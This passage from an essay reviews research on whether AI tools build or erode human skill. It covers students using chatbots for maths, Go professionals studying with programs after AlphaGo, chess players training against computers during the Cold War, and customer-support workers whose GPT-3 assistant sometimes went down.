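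The range of tasks a chatbot can do seems more important. A student using a calculator on a word problem still has to decide what to calculate, while a student with a chatbot can paste in the problem and copy out the result. The calculator studies also mostly concern students who were still being taught to calculate by hand, so the calculator added to their practice. The fourth-grade result would fit this explanation if children that age were still learning the arithmetic the calculator did for them, but one bad result among so many grades could also be chance.

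On this view, the comparison is less reassuring about fractions than about most of mathematics. Liu and colleagues chose fractions, a skill that both calculators and chatbots can take over completely. They argue that the skill still matters because algebra depends on it, but their experiments don't test this claim.

### From one session to several years

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away, and it is unknown whether the students and programmers later made up the practice they had missed. The four Turkish sessions covered about 15% of a term's maths, but a student who copied answers in them may have revised properly before the final exam. The five-point loss therefore cannot be multiplied by the number of lessons in a school year, though it may not stay at five points either, because later topics build on earlier ones.

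Longer studies have weaker designs. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online maths course. After ChatGPT came out, students finished word problems faster when unsupervised, but not when supervised. They later did worse on word problems in supervised tests. The course chose some of the test questions at random, so its software could not give particular students harder ones. But students were not randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, and those who took the course after its release may have differed from earlier students in other ways.

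Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores were higher and their closed-book exam scores lower, and they later did worse on entrance exams. This matches the pattern in the Turkish experiment, but over a much longer period. However, students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already falling behind.

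Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, doesn't enforce any limits on AI. The results are consistent with the competitions admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. An employer who sees only the online results may not be able to tell the two groups apart, since both can produce the same work with AI.

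Even a longer study needs a comparison group that learned without AI. *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) tracked undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted practice questions. How much they retained depended on how they practised afterwards. But they had all used AI in the first session, so the study can't show whether they would have retained more without it.

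*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why AI's effects on learning are hard to measure. Experiments can test what people learn, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage records cover millions of people but show only what they do with skills they already have. A school system could partly address this by randomly assigning whole schools to different kinds of assistant for a year, then testing students without AI at the end of the year and again after the summer. Even those results might not predict what happens at work, where people get years of feedback on real tasks. Some of these people, including Go players and customer-support workers, have kept what they learned from an AI.

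## Go players and customer-support workers who learned from AI

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Professionals are not allowed to use a computer during a match, and records of the moves in most major games survive, so researchers can check whether players who study with a program play better without it.

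Professional Go players had little to learn from computers until March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, but in February 2017 the developer of Leela, a public program, added similar methods to Leela. Professionals could then study with a program stronger than any of them.

Such a program estimates each player's chance of winning from any position. It also suggests several moves, with the chance of winning after each and the replies to expect. Players use it to prepare openings and review their games. If the best move would have given a player a 55% chance of winning and the move they chose gave them 50%, the mistake lowered their chance by five percentage points. Before these programs, players replayed their games together and argued about which move was the mistake.

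Most decision aids give advice before the user decides. A Go player who reviews a finished game with an AI gets the advice afterwards and can compare it with the moves they chose alone.

### Better moves after 2016

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program, KataGo, to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For the first 60 moves of each game, it compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's choice. The quality of professionals' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

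Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not previously seen in their records. After 2016 these new moves tended to come earlier in the game and were much better than new moves had been before. The table gives the estimated quality of moves, in percentage points of winning chance, compared with ordinary moves before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
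|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals used to lose about 0.6 points on average when they tried a new move, and now lose about 0.1. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved play partly by encouraging players to abandon traditional sequences. The new moves can't explain much of the improvement, because each game has only one of them and ordinary moves improved too. Leaving familiar sequences early might still lead to better positions later, but the study doesn't establish that.

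Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, concentrated on the years around Leela's release. They analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019. Each player makes 15 of those moves, so they scored a player's opening as

Q = (1/15) Σ (pₙ − p*ₙ),

where pₙ is the chance of winning after the player's nth move and p*ₙ is the chance after the program's best move. A perfect opening scores zero. Before Leela's release, the average move cost players 2.47 percentage points, and afterwards it cost about 0.76 points less, an improvement of roughly 30%. Players also chose the program's favourite move more often. The number of serious errors fell by about a third.

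Players at every level improved, the weakest by up to 49% and the top tenth by up to 45%. Players under 27 improved more than older players and won 58.5% of games against them after the release, up from 53.1% before it.

Neither study had a comparison group that never used AI, because any professional could get the programs. Even so, the programs probably caused the rise in move quality. Older players and Japanese players, who probably used the programs less, improved less than younger players and those in China and South Korea. Younger players had not been improving faster than older ones before the release. If older players used the programs as well, comparing the two age groups understates the benefit.

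### Memorised openings and better judgement

A player could improve in these studies by memorising the program's openings. That would still be a gain in unassisted skill, since the player has to remember the moves during the match. But it would help only in positions they had studied.

Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether memorisation explained the improvement. About 60% of professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves also improved. Moves that players made just after an opponent departed from the program's choices improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.

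These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players repeat whole sequences of best moves, but they are less effective at ruling out other kinds. The programs that players study with show several good moves, so a player who chooses the second-best may have memorised it. Players also learn standard sequences for a single corner of the board, and a familiar corner can appear even when the game as a whole is new.

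The gains were concentrated in the opening, where memory helps most. In Choi and colleagues' data, younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. If every move counts equally, the average for the remaining 150 moves was only about 0.02. Choi and colleagues think players learn most from AI in the opening because the number of possible continuations makes moves there hardest for people to judge. The measure may also miss some later improvement, since a poor move barely changes the chance of winning when a game is almost decided.

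So professionals clearly know better openings than they did, and their judgement in unfamiliar positions has probably improved too, though by less. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, make the stronger claim that players have also learned from AI to manage more complex positions later in the game. They had KataGo predict who would end up with each part of the board, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. From these links they calculated a score, which they call tension, that is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links.) Professionals' games have had more tension since 2016, which Cerioli and colleagues interpret as a sign of this learning.

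The timing doesn't fit this well. In their data, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals. Choi and colleagues found that professionals' moves did not improve when a version of one of those programs, Crazy Stone, came out in 2015. High tension also doesn't mean good play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce even more for most of the game. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people's error rate in even games still climbs through the late middlegame, as fights accumulate.

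Other research reportedly found that players exposed to AI converged on fewer patterns. This can be true even if players now leave old sequences sooner, because many of them may be switching to the same new moves.

### Chess computers as training partners

Chess players could practise against computers 40 years earlier, when the machines were far from superhuman. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studies the effect of this practice using a difference in access during the Cold War. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get them until 1989. The study draws on records of more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

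Access to the machines raised players' ratings by about 11 points on the Elo scale, which predicts a player's average score against an opponent as

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 11 points turns an even contest into an expected score of about 51.6%. The difference between the two regions appeared after 1977 and disappeared once Soviet players had computers too. A direct measure of the quality of moves also pointed towards improvement, but that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

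Gaessler and Piezunka measured whether players could have bought a chess computer, not whether they used one, so the effect on actual users was probably larger. Only players weaker than the best computer of the day benefited. The benefit was larger where there were fewer chess events, which is consistent with players using the computers in place of human opponents.

Training against a machine also seems to have left players with a weakness. When an opponent made a serious mistake, players with access to chess computers were less likely than others to turn it into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers don't make the careless mistakes that tired people do, so players had less practice at exploiting those mistakes. Players with chess computers also entered fewer tournaments, where they would have faced such mistakes.

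### An assistant for customer support

Go and chess players use computers mainly for study, but customer-support workers get advice while they work, which makes them more like the doctors and programmers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. An average chat took about 40 minutes, and the worker spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

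The assistant was a version of the language model GPT-3. Its developers had trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. It followed each conversation and suggested what to write next, or linked to a relevant page of the company's technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because everyone first needed a three-hour training session that only two people could teach. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to training at once. Workers in the same office therefore started at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare those who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. Managers chose somewhat better workers to go first, but the researchers compared each worker's results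 with that worker's own earlier ones.

Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. New workers benefited most, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing on this measure. Workers who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems per hour after two months. Those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

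These figures all measure performance with the assistant's help. A new worker who copied good suggestions would produce the same figures without learning anything. Workers also wrote more fluent English, and the weaker ones began to write more like the best, but both changes could also have occurred without learning, because the assistant had drafted some of the text.

### What happened during outages

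The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the larger outages to see how people worked without the assistant after they had got used to it.

Before they had the assistant, workers took about 43 minutes per chat. After they got it, their chats were 10–15% shorter when it was working and 15–25% shorter during outages. Workers were hardly any faster than before if an outage came after one month of using the assistant, but clearly faster if it came after three. One would expect this pattern if they were gradually learning from the suggestions.

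In some ways an outage is a very good test. Nobody could prepare for it, and whether it affected a particular worker could depend on their login time or server, which have nothing to do with skill. It tested workers on real work after weeks or months of use instead of a single session. It comes closer to measuring a skilling effect than anything else in the research on language models at work.

But the only result available for individual chats was how long they took, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell whether workers solved as many problems during outages. A worker who gave up sooner, or told customers to come back later, would also have had shorter chats.

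The size of the effect is suspicious too. Taken literally, the figures mean that people worked faster when the assistant was broken than when it was working. This is more likely to be because the outage estimates are imprecise, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, or because customers happened to bring easier problems during outages, than because reading suggestions takes time. Outages were rare, so a few unusual hours could strongly affect the estimates.

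Support workers also get faster with experience, whether or not they have an assistant. The analysis adjusts for how long each person had been in the job, but it leaves out everyone who never got the assistant. The researchers therefore had to estimate how quickly people improve without it from workers who were still waiting for it, and fewer of them remained each month. If the adjustment was too small, some of the improvement from experience would look like learning from AI.

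Workers who had followed the suggestions most closely in their first month were much faster during outages, while those who had followed them least showed no improvement. This counts against ordinary experience as the explanation, since it should have helped both groups. However, workers chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and keen learners may have been more willing to try them. The company also counted a suggestion as followed if the worker typed something very similar, so some of the closest followers may already have written that way.

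The outages are therefore reasonable evidence that months of using the assistant didn't make these workers slower when it was unavailable, and weaker evidence that the assistant taught them something. Tsipursky also calls the evidence from outages suggestive in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026). A company could get much better evidence by turning the assistant off for randomly chosen workers on randomly chosen days and recording how many problems they solved.

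### The most skilled workers

With the assistant, the best support workers resolved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the assistant's suggestions may have distracted these workers, or the workers may have accepted an adequate reply instead of taking the time to write a better one. The second explanation fits the finding that the share of suggestions the best workers followed rose over time as quickly as it did for everyone else.

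Some of this decline may be regression to the mean, since the researchers identified the best workers by their results over the previous three months. They checked for this and found no sign that the best and worst workers were converging in problems resolved per hour, but the decline was in a different measure.

A more recent experiment makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised trial of an AI customer-service assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customers' ratings rose most for workers who started with the lowest ratings, and fell for those who started with the highest. In a randomised trial, regression to the mean should lower top workers' ratings equally with and without the assistant, so it shouldn't produce a difference between the two groups.

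Neither study shows that the best workers lost any skill. These workers' results fell while the assistant was on, and nobody has reported separately how they did without it. The paper on the Alibaba trial leaves long-term learning and deskilling to future research. If the best workers stop writing their own replies, the company also loses the examples it uses to train the assistant.

### When an aid teaches

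In all three settings, people learned only from an aid that was better than they were. Crazy Stone didn't help professional Go players, but even the best of them could learn from programs that were stronger than any human. Chess computers didn't help people who could already beat them, and the best support workers had little to gain from an assistant trained to imitate people like them.

Go players and support workers also found out quickly whether a choice was good. A Go program evaluates a move immediately. A support worker sees how the customer reacts to a reply, although a friendly reaction doesn't prove that the advice was right.

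The players and support workers also kept practising without help. Competition rules required this of Go and chess players. Support workers often did so because the assistant made no suggestions in 30–40% of chats, even when it was working, and they followed an average of only 38% of the suggestions it did make.

Finally, they could compare the advice with a choice of their own. This is clearest in Go, where the player has already made the move. In customer support, the suggestion may appear before the worker has thought of a reply. Tsipursky proposes that workers learn by revising a suggested reply and seeing how the customer responds, but notes that nobody has tested this explanation directly.

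Seeing a better choice may not be enough to learn from it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, found that observing an AI's moves alone may bring no meaningful improvement, while observing its reasoning seems to help. This fits the timing in Choi and colleagues' data. Professionals could see how AlphaGo played from March 2016, but the average quality of their moves rose only after they could use Leela to examine positions themselves. With Leela, a player can try another move and see how the program would answer it, although the program doesn't explain in words why a move is good.

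Feedback and unaided work don't guarantee a gain in skill. Students in the Turkish schools who used the guided tutor had both, yet learned no more than those who had only their books. But they had just four sessions with the tutor, while the support workers used their assistant for months and the Go professionals used their programs for years.
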